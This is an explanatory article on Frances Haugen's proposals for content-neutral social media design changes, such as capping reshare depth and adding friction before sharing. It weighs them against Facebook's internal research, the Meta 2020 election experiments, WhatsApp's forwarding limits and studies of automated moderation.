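# Frances Haugen's proposals for content-neutral changes to social media design

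## What Haugen proposed and why she preferred it to removing posts

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, proposed design changes that would slow the spread of every post on a social media platform, whatever the post says. She offered them as an alternative to finding and removing harmful posts. Such measures are usually called content-neutral, or content-agnostic, because the same rule applies to a false rumour and a birthday photo, and nobody has to judge which is which. Her best-known example would remove the one-click share button once a post had passed through two reshares.

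Haugen worked on search quality at Google and ran the ranking of Pinterest's home feed before joining Facebook in 2019. She told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that she joined because someone close to her had become radicalised online. At Facebook she was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. In 2021 she left and disclosed 22,000 pages of internal documents, according to WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023). The Wall Street Journal based its "Facebook Files" series on them. The company renamed itself Meta within weeks of her Senate testimony in October 2021.

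### How posts spread, and what she would change

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Friends, pages and groups post far more than anyone will read, so software has to choose which posts to show. Haugen gave the example of a group with half a million members that produces 500 or 1,000 posts a day, of which only three get delivered. Under engagement-based ranking, the software estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or reshare each post, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

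A reshare is a copy of someone else's post that a user passes on to their own friends or followers with one click. Each reshare makes the post available to a new audience, and the ranking software scores it again for every person in that audience. A post that provokes reactions therefore ranks higher in each feed and reaches more feeds. Haugen worried that, because anger is the easiest reaction to provoke, a system built to maximise reactions favours extreme posts, even though nobody at the company intended it to.

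Haugen therefore proposed that Facebook grey out the share button after two reshares, so that anyone further along the chain has to copy and paste. She also wanted people to have to click on a link before resharing it. Feeds would rely less on predicted engagement and show more from friends and family, perhaps in chronological order. Very large groups would have to supply their own moderators. She also wanted Facebook to switch on the emergency settings it had used around elections well before a crisis.

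### The case against relying on takedowns

Haugen made her argument at greatest length on 25 October 2021, before the committee of MPs and peers examining Britain's draft Online Safety Bill; the transcript is UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). She said Facebook's safety strategy was to keep engagement-based ranking, which it knew to be dangerous, and trust AI to pick out the bad posts. According to her, Mark Zuckerberg had admitted the danger in a 2018 paper. Such a strategy depends on how well the AI identifies bad posts. For this, Facebook relies mostly on classifiers, automated systems that label a post as, say, hate speech or terrorism.

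Haugen said the documents she had seen showed that Facebook removed only 3 to 5% of hate speech and 0.8% of content inciting violence. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, asked her to reconcile this with the 97% in Facebook's public reports. She replied that the 97% is a share of what Facebook removes, not of all the hate speech that exists.

Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages in a month. Classifiers find 3,880 of them, and moderators take down another 120 after users complain. Facebook's published rate would be 97%, the share of the 4,000 removed posts that its software found. But Facebook would have removed only 4% of the hateful messages, leaving 96,000 up. If the classifiers got worse and found only 1,940, and moderators removed only 60 after complaints, the published rate would still be 97%. Haugen accepted that the number was accurate, but called it "dancing with data" because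 it measures something that nobody outside the company was asking about.

Her own figure is less certain than the contrast suggests. It relies on an internal estimate of how much hate speech there is. She expected the figure to vary between documents, and Collins quoted 2 to 3%. A removal rate also leaves out demotion, where the company keeps a post up but shows it to fewer people. Facebook could also reply that hate speech makes up only a tiny share of what people see. Haugen anticipated this reply and doubted that a company that detected hate speech so poorly could measure that share. She also argued that an average hides the danger if a small part of the population receives most of the material.

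The software also made the opposite error. Haugen told the committee that in one at-risk country, Facebook's systems flagged 76% of counterterrorism speech as terrorism and took it down. Missed hate speech and wrongly deleted counterterrorism posts are linked because a classifier gives each post a score, and the company picks the score above which it acts. Lowering that threshold catches more extremists but also more of the people arguing against them, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

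Haugen drew numbers like these from research she had not done herself. Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* reports that Facebook employees complained about this, arguing that finding documents on a server does not qualify a person to describe the underlying research. The complaint has some merit for the 76% figure, which she gave from memory, without a sample size or the name of the country.

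Better classifiers cost money, and Facebook has to pay again for each language. Facebook said it supported 50 languages, but Haugen told the UK Parliament committee that most of them had a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English had. Ethiopia has about 100 million people and, by her count, six languages, of which Facebook supported two. Myanmar had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation. One of the MPs, Dean Russell, gave an example in English. A Facebook user had written that they wanted to give him a "Glasgow hug", which means a stabbing, and when someone reported the post, Facebook at first found no breach of its rules. Haugen thought the company would probably learn nothing from the correction.

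Haugen told WBUR that Facebook counted nothing as false unless an outside fact-checker had examined it. She realised within a couple of months that this put her team's goal out of reach. In London she added that fact-checking could catch only claims that had already gone viral, with audiences of half a million or a million. A limit on resharing doesn't require anyone to judge or translate a post. It depends only on the length of the reshare chain, so it works the same way in Amharic as in English.

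Haugen said Facebook liked to present safety as inseparable from censorship. She called this a false choice, because the company could make many changes that didn't touch anyone's opinions and would reduce growth by only half a percentage point or a whole one. She said it had refused to give up even those "slivers". Her accounting was loose, since she treated one per cent of growth, session length and revenue as equivalent. One change she wanted would also have taken more than a sliver. Later in the same session, she bet that people would view 20% less content a day under a chronological feed, which would be a much larger loss for a company that sells advertising.

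### How she wanted change to come about

When Baroness Kidron asked whether the Bill could make slower sharing and smaller groups mandatory, Haugen proposed a procedure for regulating the company rather than asking Parliament to write a two-reshare limit into law. The company would have to produce a risk assessment of its product to a standard set in advance, "because Facebook will give you a bad one if it can". The regulator would also collect reports of harm from the public, put them to the company and demand a plan for each. It would send back any plan that was not good enough.

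Haugen wanted Facebook to publish data so that others could check its risk assessments. It would disclose which safety systems it ran in which languages, show samples of posts at different classifier scores, and release results from the experiments it constantly ran. She also wanted the assessments to break users into segments. She said Facebook could already do this and that its own analysis had found that 4% of segments received 80% of the misinformation, a concentration that would not show up in an average.

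She preferred a procedure because companies find ways around fixed rules, whereas a duty to explain and repair can still apply when they do. But such a duty does not require a content-neutral remedy. A platform ordered to reduce a risk can slow down sharing or delete more posts, and deletions may be easier to show a regulator. She was also not perfectly consistent, since she said large groups should be required to have moderators, and Platformer interpreted her Senate testimony as a call to ban engagement-based ranking outright.

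Haugen urged Congress to approach Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, "with eyes open to the consequences of reform" (Gordon, 2021, *House hearing on social media reform with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen*). She still favoured lifting the shield for some engagement-driven ranking.

### Free assembly, unequal burdens and the charge of censorship

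A rule that slows all posts equally doesn't judge opinions, but it still restricts how people can share them. Alec Muffett, a security engineer who used to work at Facebook, objected that viral speech is a form of free assembly. A post goes viral because many people, one after another, decide to pass it on, much as a march grows when bystanders join it. On this view, a reshare cap is like a limit on the size of marches, which would restrict every cause that depends on a crowd, regardless of its politics.

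This would be hard to dismiss for an urgent call to protest or footage of police violence, because their value depends mostly on speed.

The crowd analogy is weaker in two respects. Haugen's cap still lets people copy and paste a post, so it slows sharing but does not stop it. Crowds on Facebook also form with the help of ranking software, which selects the posts that get a chance to draw one. Debbie Abrahams, an MP on the UK Parliament committee, cited another former employee, Sophie Zhang, as saying that people have freedom of expression but no freedom of amplification. Haugen replied that Facebook refused to acknowledge its own power over amplification.

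A content-neutral rule can also affect some speakers more than others. A reshare cap barely affects an account with a million followers, because its posts reach them directly. But a tenant with 200 friends who films a fire in her building depends on strangers passing the video along. The effect may also be partisan. The host of Newcomer's *Talking Threads With the Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* was disappointed that she would not engage with what he saw as an obvious asymmetry, that Republicans post more of what Democrats would call misinformation. If he is right, a measure that cuts misinformation will cut one party's posts more, even if the rule ignores content. Haugen's best answer is that the existing design is not neutral either. She argued in London that good publishers already post all they have, while bad actors study the algorithm and learn to exploit it. That is a reason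 to change the design, but it doesn't solve the problem a reshare cap creates for people with few followers.

Platformer cites the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who says that US laws regulating speech algorithms would probably face First Amendment scrutiny, even if they were content-neutral. A company that capped reshares voluntarily would not face that scrutiny.

Some of Haugen's critics accused her of wanting more censorship. She told the committee that parts of the internet had cast her as "a plant", and that the documents were full of solutions "that do not involve picking good and bad ideas". This reply is sound for the reshare cap and the click-before-sharing rule, but it applies less well to her evidence as a whole. In the same session she took two positions that require somebody to judge content or speakers. She warned that the Bill would have much less impact if it left out content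 that is legal but harmful, and she objected to treating a random blogger like an established news outlet.

### Language models and the end of US fact-checking

Haugen's most sweeping remark in London was that any system that relies on AI for its solution "is a system that is going to fail". She softened this later in the session, telling Russell that content-based methods could be much better than they were and that if Facebook meant to keep using AI, it should at least make sure the AI could handle Scottish English.

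In Semafor's *10 Minute Text*, an exchange about her 2023 memoir *The Power of One*, Haugen said that safety by content moderation "doesn't scale linguistically" because rewriting safety systems for smaller languages is not cost-effective. The classifiers of 2021 usually learned from large sets of labelled examples in each language. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can judge a post against a written policy and already has some knowledge of many languages. Much less needs rewriting for each language as a result, which undercuts the economic part of her case.

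*HateDay* (2025), by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, tested the accuracy of publicly available detection models on a random sample of one day's tweets in eight languages. The models performed far worse than academic test sets had suggested, and their performance was especially low outside European languages. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), by David Hartmann and colleagues, tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with five million queries. The services missed coded hate speech and also flagged speech that argued against hate, the same kind of mistake as the 76%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are poor evidence of what is possible in late 2026. Haugen's prediction of certain failure now looks too strong. A more modest version is easier to defend: however well a model applies a definition of terrorism, someone still has to write the definition,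 and people who reject it will call the result censorship.

Meta pulled back from content moderation for its own reasons. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and limited automatic scanning mainly to illegal and severe material. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The US fact-checking programme ended that April. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about 50%, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. Several policies changed at once, so nobody can say how much of this came from dropping the fact-checkers.

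The changes in the announcement shrank the system that Haugen distrusted but did not replace it with a limit on resharing. She did not welcome the wider cuts to safety work across the industry. In June 2026, she told El País that Meta had spent about two years hiring safety staff after her disclosures, until Elon Musk dismissed the safety and moderation team at X and showed that doing so had no consequences. She said that other companies followed and that "we may be worse off today" than in 2021. She also said that regulators had not fully used their powers under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

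Her view of the remedy has changed little. In October 2026 she was still arguing that design choices that reward virality cause the trouble, and that design fixes can often reduce harm without censorship, as summarised in Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026). She now puts more emphasis on children, lawsuits and transparency, and lately on chatbots that act as teenagers' friends. She has also become more interested in what makes a company act. In Jahn (2026), *Meta will complain for as long as it can*, she pointed out that Meta announced private accounts and parental controls for teenagers in autumn 2024, when Australia was hinting at a ban on social media for children. She credits the threat of a ban with getting Meta to act, but in the Reason interview she argued against sweeping bans for minors.

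## Limiting how far a post can be reshared

Haugen used an example with four imaginary users to explain her reshare cap to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. Alice posts something, Bob reshares it, Carol reshares Bob's copy, and Carol's copy appears in Dan's feed. Under the cap, Dan would be the first who had to copy and paste the post to share it.

Reshare depth is the number of reshares between the original post and the copy a user sees. If Bob reshares Alice's post and Carol reshares Bob's copy, Alice's post is at depth 0, Bob's copy is at depth 1 and Carol's is at depth 2. Dan can still see Carol's copy. The cap only stops him from making a copy at depth 3 with one click, which also prevents any reshares of that copy. Facebook's engineers mostly tested a different measure, which demoted copies from depth 2 onwards and left the share button unchanged.

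| Depth | Copy | Haugen's cap | Facebook's demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice's original | No change | No change |
| 1 | Bob's reshare | No change | No change |
| 2 | Carol's reshare, in Dan's feed | Dan sees it as usual but has no share button | Dan is less likely to see it but can share it with one click |
| 3 or more | Dan's reshare and later ones | Possible only by copying and pasting | Lower in feeds, one-click sharing still works |

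Results for a demotion therefore don't carry over to a cap. Suppose a demotion cuts the views of a rumour by a third. Most of the lost views may have been at depth 2, and a cap would leave all of those in place. A cap could do more against a rumour that people are keen to share, which can be passed on another twenty times despite a lower place in the feed. Under the cap it would stop unless somebody copied it.

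### Facebook's internal measurements

The best evidence for stopping at two reshares comes from a 2019 internal Facebook study, which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz made public in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook’s Own Research* (2021). Social Media Today quotes its main results. A reshare of a reshare was four times as likely to be misinformation as a typical photo or link on Facebook. After a few more reshares, it was five to ten times as likely, and in India, deep reshares (depth 2 or more) were twenty times as likely.

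The study also found that deep reshares accounted for 38% of the views of links containing misinformation and 65% of the views of photo misinformation. They accounted for about 20% of the views of posts from Pages, the public profiles that companies, politicians and news outlets use.

Out of every 1,000 views of false links, 380 came at depth 2 or beyond. For false photos the number was 650, and for Page posts about 200. These are upper bounds on what Haugen's cap could remove, because they include views at depth 2, which the cap allows. In an invented example, if 150 of the 380 link views were at exactly depth 2, the cap would block the other 230. If users then restored 50 of those by copying and pasting, the cap would remove 180, or 18% of all views of false links instead of 38%. Other posts would also fill the gaps in people's feeds, and some of those would be false too. The upper bounds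 assume that people go on posting the same things. If a cap made rumours less rewarding to write, the reduction could be larger.

A cap would still mostly stop harmless posts. If one in 100 ordinary photos or links were misinformation, a fourfold risk would mean four in 100 deep reshares were, and the other 96 would be harmless posts such as recipes, jokes and news. Even at India's ratio, 80 of the 100 would be harmless.

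Facebook also demoted deep reshares in a 2019 experiment. Its internal documents record less misinformation, violence and bullying, with no change in daily users, time spent or sessions. The only loss was in meaningful social interactions (MSI), the points-based measure of engagement that Facebook had introduced in 2018 and used to rank posts and set company goals. Haugen told the Joint Committee that thousands of employees were trying to move this metric, and that people were scared to change it because colleagues could lose their bonuses.

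When Facebook limited the distribution of deep reshares in Myanmar, it recorded a fall of nearly 50% in photo misinformation, but it still planned to roll the measure back. A fall that large is believable, since false photos depended on deep reshares more than false links did. However, it is unclear how accurately Facebook could count false photos in Myanmar, because it had no misinformation classifier there.

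Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement from a team working on societal violence, gives the company's reasons for using such measures. The team planned a month-long test in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. The test would cover 4% of users, split evenly among a control group and three test groups. For the first test group, Facebook would apply the depth demotion. For the second, it would slow down posts that were moving quickly along the reshare chain. For the third, it would remove from the ranking score a prediction of the reactions a post would draw further down the chain, a change it had so far made only for political and health posts.

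The team chose content-agnostic measures because fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly. It also thought them "more defensible" than judgement calls on individual posts. Haugen later made a similar case in London. The team reported that in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia these measures caught a larger share of the content that might lead to violence than anything else it had tried.

High recall alone is weak evidence for a rule, since a rule that demoted every post would have perfect recall. It also matters how much harmless or useful material the rule pushes down. The announcement gives no figure for that, although the team planned to track the effect on what it called "essential content". When a colleague asked whether the link between depth and misinformation had been established only in the United States, the reply cited analyses for India and Indonesia and the earlier demotions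 in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and promised more robust data from the new experiment. The announcement contains no results. It also describes the measures as intended for crises, whereas Haugen wanted her cap to be permanent.

A test on 1% of users also can't show how much the demotion shortens reshare chains. If Dan is in the test group and his friends are not, the demotion changes what Dan sees, but the post still spreads among everyone else. Measuring the effect would require a test that covered a whole country, or a cluster of people who mostly know one another.

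Haugen told the committee that a two-reshare cap "has the same impact as the entire third party fact-checking system", but she cited no document for the comparison. Neither the reshare-depth figures nor the Big Levers announcement supports it, and the announcement presents the measures as a way to fill gaps in fact-checking. The claim is unproven in general, though it could easily be true in a country with almost no fact-checkers, where fact-checking would have little impact.

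### Taking reshares out of the feed

The closest outside test of her idea comes from a group of studies that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

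The experiments all used the same design. In August 2020 Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. Those who accepted agreed to answer five surveys and share data on their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of them saw an altered feed, while a control group kept the normal one. The researchers then weighted the results to better represent all users.

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which removed every reshare from the test group's feeds, whether it came from a friend, a group or a Page. Princeton SPIA gives the sample as 23,000 Facebook users. R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* gives 7,730, which may be the test group alone. Reshares had made up about a quarter of the posts people saw. Without them, the proportion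 of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. People also saw less political news, and clicked and reacted less.

Participants without reshares were also worse at recognising news events from the past week, although the researchers were unsure how far this would hold for all users. Guess explained in an interview (Grossmann, 2023, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*) that most of the political news in people's feeds arrives as reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares cut both kinds and left people less informed on balance. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarization, measured as dislike of the other side and as distance on policy, or on any other political attitude they tested.

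This is the best evidence for the objection that a limit on resharing would suppress useful posts along with bad ones. But the experiment removed far more than Haugen proposed to. When a newspaper posts an article on its Page and your sister reshares it, you see it at depth 1. The experiment hid that copy, while a two-reshare cap would let you see it and reshare it. Since only about 20% of views of Page content came from deep reshares, much of the lost news was probably in first reshares like your sister's. A cap should therefore reduce news knowledge less than the experiment did, though nobody has measured how much less.

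In another respect, the experiment did less than a cap would, because it changed only the feeds of scattered volunteers while the people around them kept resharing. A cap for everyone would also change what the volunteers' friends saw and talked about, and perhaps what people bothered to post. The experiment lasted three months, which Guess acknowledged is short for people who may have used Facebook for a decade, and Meta had emergency settings running for part of that time.

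According to Iyer, removing reshares had the side effect of reducing posts from friends, though Haugen wanted people to see more from friends and family. Friends' share of the feed fell by ten percentage points, because much of what friends post is reshared from other people. Groups gained eight of those points and Pages gained two.

The experiment also allows a rough check on Haugen's estimate that friction on reshares would make sessions about 1% shorter. No document she cited supports the figure, and the 2019 demotion had no effect on time spent. Iyer reports that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. The group without reshares therefore spent about 5% less time than the control group. A cap would remove only some reshares, so a reduction of around 1% is plausible. The reduction could be larger in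 countries where, by Haugen's account, reshares make up 35% of the feed.

The calculation leaves out the effect on people who write posts. Haugen described experiments in which Facebook gave some users a larger audience to see how they responded, because it knew that people who receive more likes and reshares post more. A cap would reduce those rewards for everyone at once, and an experiment on readers cannot detect how that would affect posting.

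Later work from the same project makes it harder to argue that reducing exposure would change minds. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%, far more than removing reshares had. It found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such material. Haugen's argument that averages hide a heavily exposed minority predicts an effect in that group. However, her gravest examples were of violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia, which surveys of American volunteers during one election cannot test.

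### How misinformation travelled in 2020

Haugen was right that false posts depended unusually heavily on long reshare chains. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the spread of about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For each of the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, they built a tree with the original post at the root and a branch for each reshare. Popular posts in general spread by broadcast, from a Page directly to its many followers. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly, through long, narrow chains from user to user. This held even among trees of the same size.

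The same data fit poorly with another claim Haugen made to the committee, that the biggest driver of misinformation was groups in which a post goes out to 500,000 people. Ordinary users started 89% of the roughly 114,000 false trees, and false posts that began in groups reached fewer people on average. If she had been right about groups, the case for her cap would have been weaker, because all 500,000 members can see a post before anyone reshares it.

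González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the long chains of reshares partly to Facebook's own rules. If fact-checkers flagged a Page for misinformation twice in 90 days, or a group three times, Facebook demoted its later posts. Individual users faced no such penalty, so misinformation spread through them instead. If that explanation is right, the depth of the chains depends on enforcement as much as on the stories being false, and it can change. Facebook extended its penalties to users in 2021. Meta has since ended US fact-checking, which supplied the ratings that triggered the penalties. Publishers of false stories now have more reason to return to Pages, where a cap on depth would hardly affect them. Among false posts with at least 100 reshares, those from Pages were also more likely to reach 100,000 views (10.6%, compared with 2.7% of those from users).

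About 1% of users accounted for most of the resharing of misinformation, which makes the copy-and-paste loophole more serious. A greyed-out button will stop someone who shares on impulse, but a person who reshares false stories every day may well learn to copy them. Copying would also reset the count, because Dan's pasted version would be a new post at depth 0. His friends could reshare it with one click, and so could their friends, before anyone had to copy it again. To close the loophole, Facebook would have to recognise copies, which people can prevent by changing a few words.

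How often people would copy a post when they could no longer reshare it depends partly on its format. One false post in the study, a block of text about Kamala Harris and abortion, drew 468,000 reshares, and anyone could have copied and pasted it in seconds. A mobile phone video alleging that poll workers were spoiling ballots drew 115,000 reshares, but to repost it as a new video, a user would have to save and upload it. The researchers counted only clicks on the share button, so they could not measure how much copying already took place.

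A rumour can also have more than one starting point. *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (2026) estimated how far retweets on Twitter would spread if some of the links between users were removed. Removing links reduced the spread only to a limited extent, because most cascades had several sources. Capping reshare depth is different from removing links, but it would face a similar problem. If 50 people independently post the same false claim, each post starts at depth 0.

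Economic theory offers a separate argument for short chains, though it fits Facebook poorly. *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018) models messages that change as people pass them on, so that the receiver learns almost nothing from a long chain. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) summarises a result of this kind, that limiting either the number of steps or the number of recipients raises the ratio of true to false messages, provided that messages change at each step. A one-click reshare is an exact copy. People who reach a cap and paste the post instead can change it, so on this theory a cap might make the remaining long chains less accurate.

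### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has imposed limits of this kind. After rumours on the service led to mob killings in India, and after criticism of its role in Brazil's 2018 elections, it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at a time. The rule didn't limit how many times a message could be passed from one user to the next. In April 2020 WhatsApp added a rule closer to Haugen's proposal. Once a message had been through five or more forwards, users could send it on to only one chat at a time.

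*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used an epidemiological model to simulate limits on how many groups a user can forward a message to. A user who receives a rumour in a group counts as exposed, and one who forwards it counts as infected and can expose every member of several other groups at once. Lowering the limit slowed the spread about tenfold, however contagious the rumour was. A slowed rumour can still reach many people eventually, but if it could start a riot, the delay might give police or journalists time to respond.

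WhatsApp reported a 70% fall worldwide in the number of "highly forwarded" messages, according to Social Media Today. This shows that a limit based on the length of the chain can change behaviour on a very large scale, and that many people did not bother to work around it. The figure is weaker evidence about misinformation, because WhatsApp measured the same forwarding that its rule restricted. Since messages are encrypted, the company could not check whether false ones fell by more than others, such as prayers and jokes. Facebook also uses software to rank posts in its feed, which WhatsApp does not do with private messages, so a limit could have quite a different effect there.

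### Recommended posts need no reshare

No published experiment appears to have capped reshare chains for a whole population of Facebook users, and the feed Haugen had in mind for her cap has since changed. In 2020, apart from advertisements, a Facebook feed contained only posts that came through a user's friends, groups and the accounts they followed, so users usually saw a stranger's post only if somebody reshared it. González-Bailón and colleagues noted that Facebook was moving towards TikTok's approach, in which software picks posts to match a user's interests, regardless of who made them.

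The move away from content shared by friends is now far advanced. In November 2025, US federal judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company. He found that Americans spent only about 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, on content from friends. The 38% and 65% figures date from 2019, when Facebook relied much more on people resharing posts. A recommended video can reach a million strangers without being reshared (depth 0), so a two-reshare cap would not slow it.

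## Adding a step before sharing and slowing fast-moving posts

A reshare cap affects a post only after two people have passed it on. Haugen also wanted to slow sharing from the first click. She called her approach "selective friction" when she spoke to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. Friction is an extra step or delay that makes an action harder without forbidding it. Selective friction applies only in certain places, such as at the share button or in a very large group, and treats all posts there the same way.

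Besides the greyed-out share button, Haugen's examples were the click-before-sharing rule and requiring moderators to review every post in groups of more than perhaps 10,000 members. Meyer (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers*, reports that she also suggested a prompt asking people whether they are sure they want to share something with a large group.

### What a small obstacle can do

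An extra step stops some people from sharing, particularly those acting on impulse. Like WhatsApp's limits, it also slows a post's spread by delaying the people who still share it. Volunteer moderators limit volume too, because they can read only so many posts in a day.

A modest drop in sharing can have a large effect because it compounds. If every 10 copies of a post led to 12 new ones, a post that started with 100 copies would produce about 620 in the tenth round of sharing. If an extra step made one person in four give up on sharing, every 10 copies would lead to only nine, and the tenth round would produce about 35. The step would therefore stop a moderately popular post, but it would only slow the most viral ones. A post that produced 20 new copies for every 10 would still produce 15 and keep growing.

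Adding a step before sharing can also reduce false posts more than true ones without anyone judging either. If a quarter of people give up at each share, 56% of the potential copies survive two shares and 6% survive ten. False posts in 2020 depended on long chains of shares more than popular posts in general did, so they would lose more copies. An accurate post that spreads from person to person, like the tenant's video of a fire in her building, would lose as many as a rumour.

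### Facebook's tests of the share button

In a 2019 test in India, Facebook found that friction reduced inflammatory posts about Kashmir. In another test outside the United States, Facebook removed the share button together with the reactions and comments section. Views of misinformation fell by 34% and views of graphic violence by 35%.

These are large effects, but Facebook changed several things at once. Without reactions and comments, the ranking software also had fewer signals for deciding which posts to promote, so the share button may account for most of the fall or very little of it. The effect on other posts also matters, because if views of everything fell by a third, misinformation would make up the same proportion of people's feeds as before.

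Facebook also did the opposite and made sharing easier, with a tool that let users post to several groups at once. Reshares to groups rose by 40 to 48%. This is clearer evidence that effort affects how much people share, since the tool mainly saved them clicks. However, the figure covers all kinds of reshares, so the effect on misinformation could be larger or smaller.

In the January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen told congressional staff investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol that Facebook knew the tool spread more misinformation but kept it because it filled people's feeds and helped groups grow. She also claimed that Facebook could have spread 20 to 70% less misinformation for a single-digit loss of profit. The 34% result falls within that range, but a Facebook without comments or reactions would probably lose far more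 profit than she described.

### Opening a link before resharing it

At the hearing transcribed in CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), Senator Brian Schatz asked Haugen what she would change immediately if she ran Facebook. She said she would share research with Congress and academics, and introduce the "soft interventions" that had been identified to protect the 2020 election. Her example was requiring people to click on a link before resharing it. She said this censored no one, and that Twitter and other companies had found it significantly reduced misinformation.

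In London she went further, saying that Twitter had accepted the cost of this change and Facebook had been unwilling to. She did not give a figure for the benefit or cost at Twitter on either occasion, or cite a document in which Facebook rejected the idea, so the contrast between the two companies rests on her word.

Requiring people to click a link before sharing it would probably do more than a prompt they can dismiss. The labels Twitter put on misleading tweets in 2020 linked to reliable information, but only 3 to 5% of people clicked on them, according to a draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023). Even with a required click, people could share an article without reading it, and the article may be as false as its headline. The rule also wouldn't affect posts without links, probably including the Kamala Harris text and the poll-worker video that spread widely in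 2020.

People can also get used to an obstacle or find a way around it. In 2020 Twitter hid some of Donald Trump's tweets behind a warning and stopped users from liking, replying to or retweeting them. Users could still retweet with a comment, which Twitter allowed because people mostly used that option to disagree. According to the January 6th Select Committee's staff, a later analysis found that retweeting with a comment quickly became another way to show support. This was an extreme case, because Twitter had singled out those tweets and Trump's supporters had strong reasons to spread them. People sharing ordinary posts might not bother to find a way around an obstacle. Still, the case is a reason to distrust results from the first few days of a test.

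Friction such as an extra click would also do little to deter people who spread material for a living. Facebook employees used the term "manufactured virality" for Pages that built large audiences by reposting things that had already gone viral. Time reports that these Pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from Pages, but only 19% of all Page views. In April 2020 employees proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook demote such Pages, whether or not their posts were true. After his feedback they gave priority to projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Time that researchers pursued the idea but that initial results showed no significant effect.

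### Moderators and invitations in large groups

Haugen thought groups of under 1,000 people were wonderful but very large ones acted as amplifiers. She argued that a valuable enough group would easily find volunteer moderators, and that having to review every post would limit how much it could publish.

The first "Stop the Steal" group, which Trump supporters created on 4 November 2020 to dispute the election result, is a hard test of this idea. It gained 361,292 members and 7,334 posts in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. That is about 330 posts an hour. If a moderator needed 30 seconds for each post, three people working without a break could have kept up with the average flow, and a group that popular could easily have found three moderators.

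The volunteers would also have come from the movement itself. Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw Facebook's work on abusive groups, noted that users rarely reported the most worrying groups. Her team suspected this was because the members were so alike. Moderators who share a group's views may approve the same posts that its members don't report. Haugen's rule also covers only posts, but this group had 206,196 comments as well. Reviewing the comments at the same speed would have taken nearly 80 people. Facebook's software was particularly bad at finding hate speech and incitement in comments.

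The rule would still make someone answerable for what a group published. Before the election, Facebook required administrators of especially risky political and health groups to approve posts or members. It found that this clarified the administrators' intentions, which helped it decide whether to close a group. But using the rule in this way means judging content again.

Groups also grow through invitations. Haugen told the Joint Committee that one user could invite about 2,200 people a day to a group. The group's posts would appear in invitees' feeds for a month, even if they never accepted, and reacting to one counted as following the group. In mid-October 2020, Facebook reduced the limit to 100.

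Facebook later found that lower invitation limits reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29%, new memberships by 3 to 5% and the number of groups active each day by 1 to 2%. It found no statistically significant effect on the outcomes it cared about most. Its evidence of a benefit was anecdotal. On 4 November, 400 people promoting Stop the Steal hit the limit, and another 250 did the next day. The group still passed 360,000 members. Across the Stop the Steal groups, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, and some of them got around the limit by using several accounts.

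### Break-the-glass measures and 6 January

The invitation limit was one of 63 "break-the-glass" measures, temporary settings that Facebook prepared for the 2020 election to slow or reduce the spread of risky material. Haugen compared them to the brake on a car, which a driver can press lightly or hard.

Haugen's favourite example was live video. Facebook wanted live videos near the top of people's feeds, so it multiplied their ranking scores. She said the company could multiply them by 600 or by 60. If an ordinary post scored 100 and a live video scored 1, multiplying by 600 would put the video far ahead of the post, while multiplying by 60 would leave it behind. The multiplier does not depend on what the video contains. Haugen said the rioters at the Capitol had used live video to coordinate.

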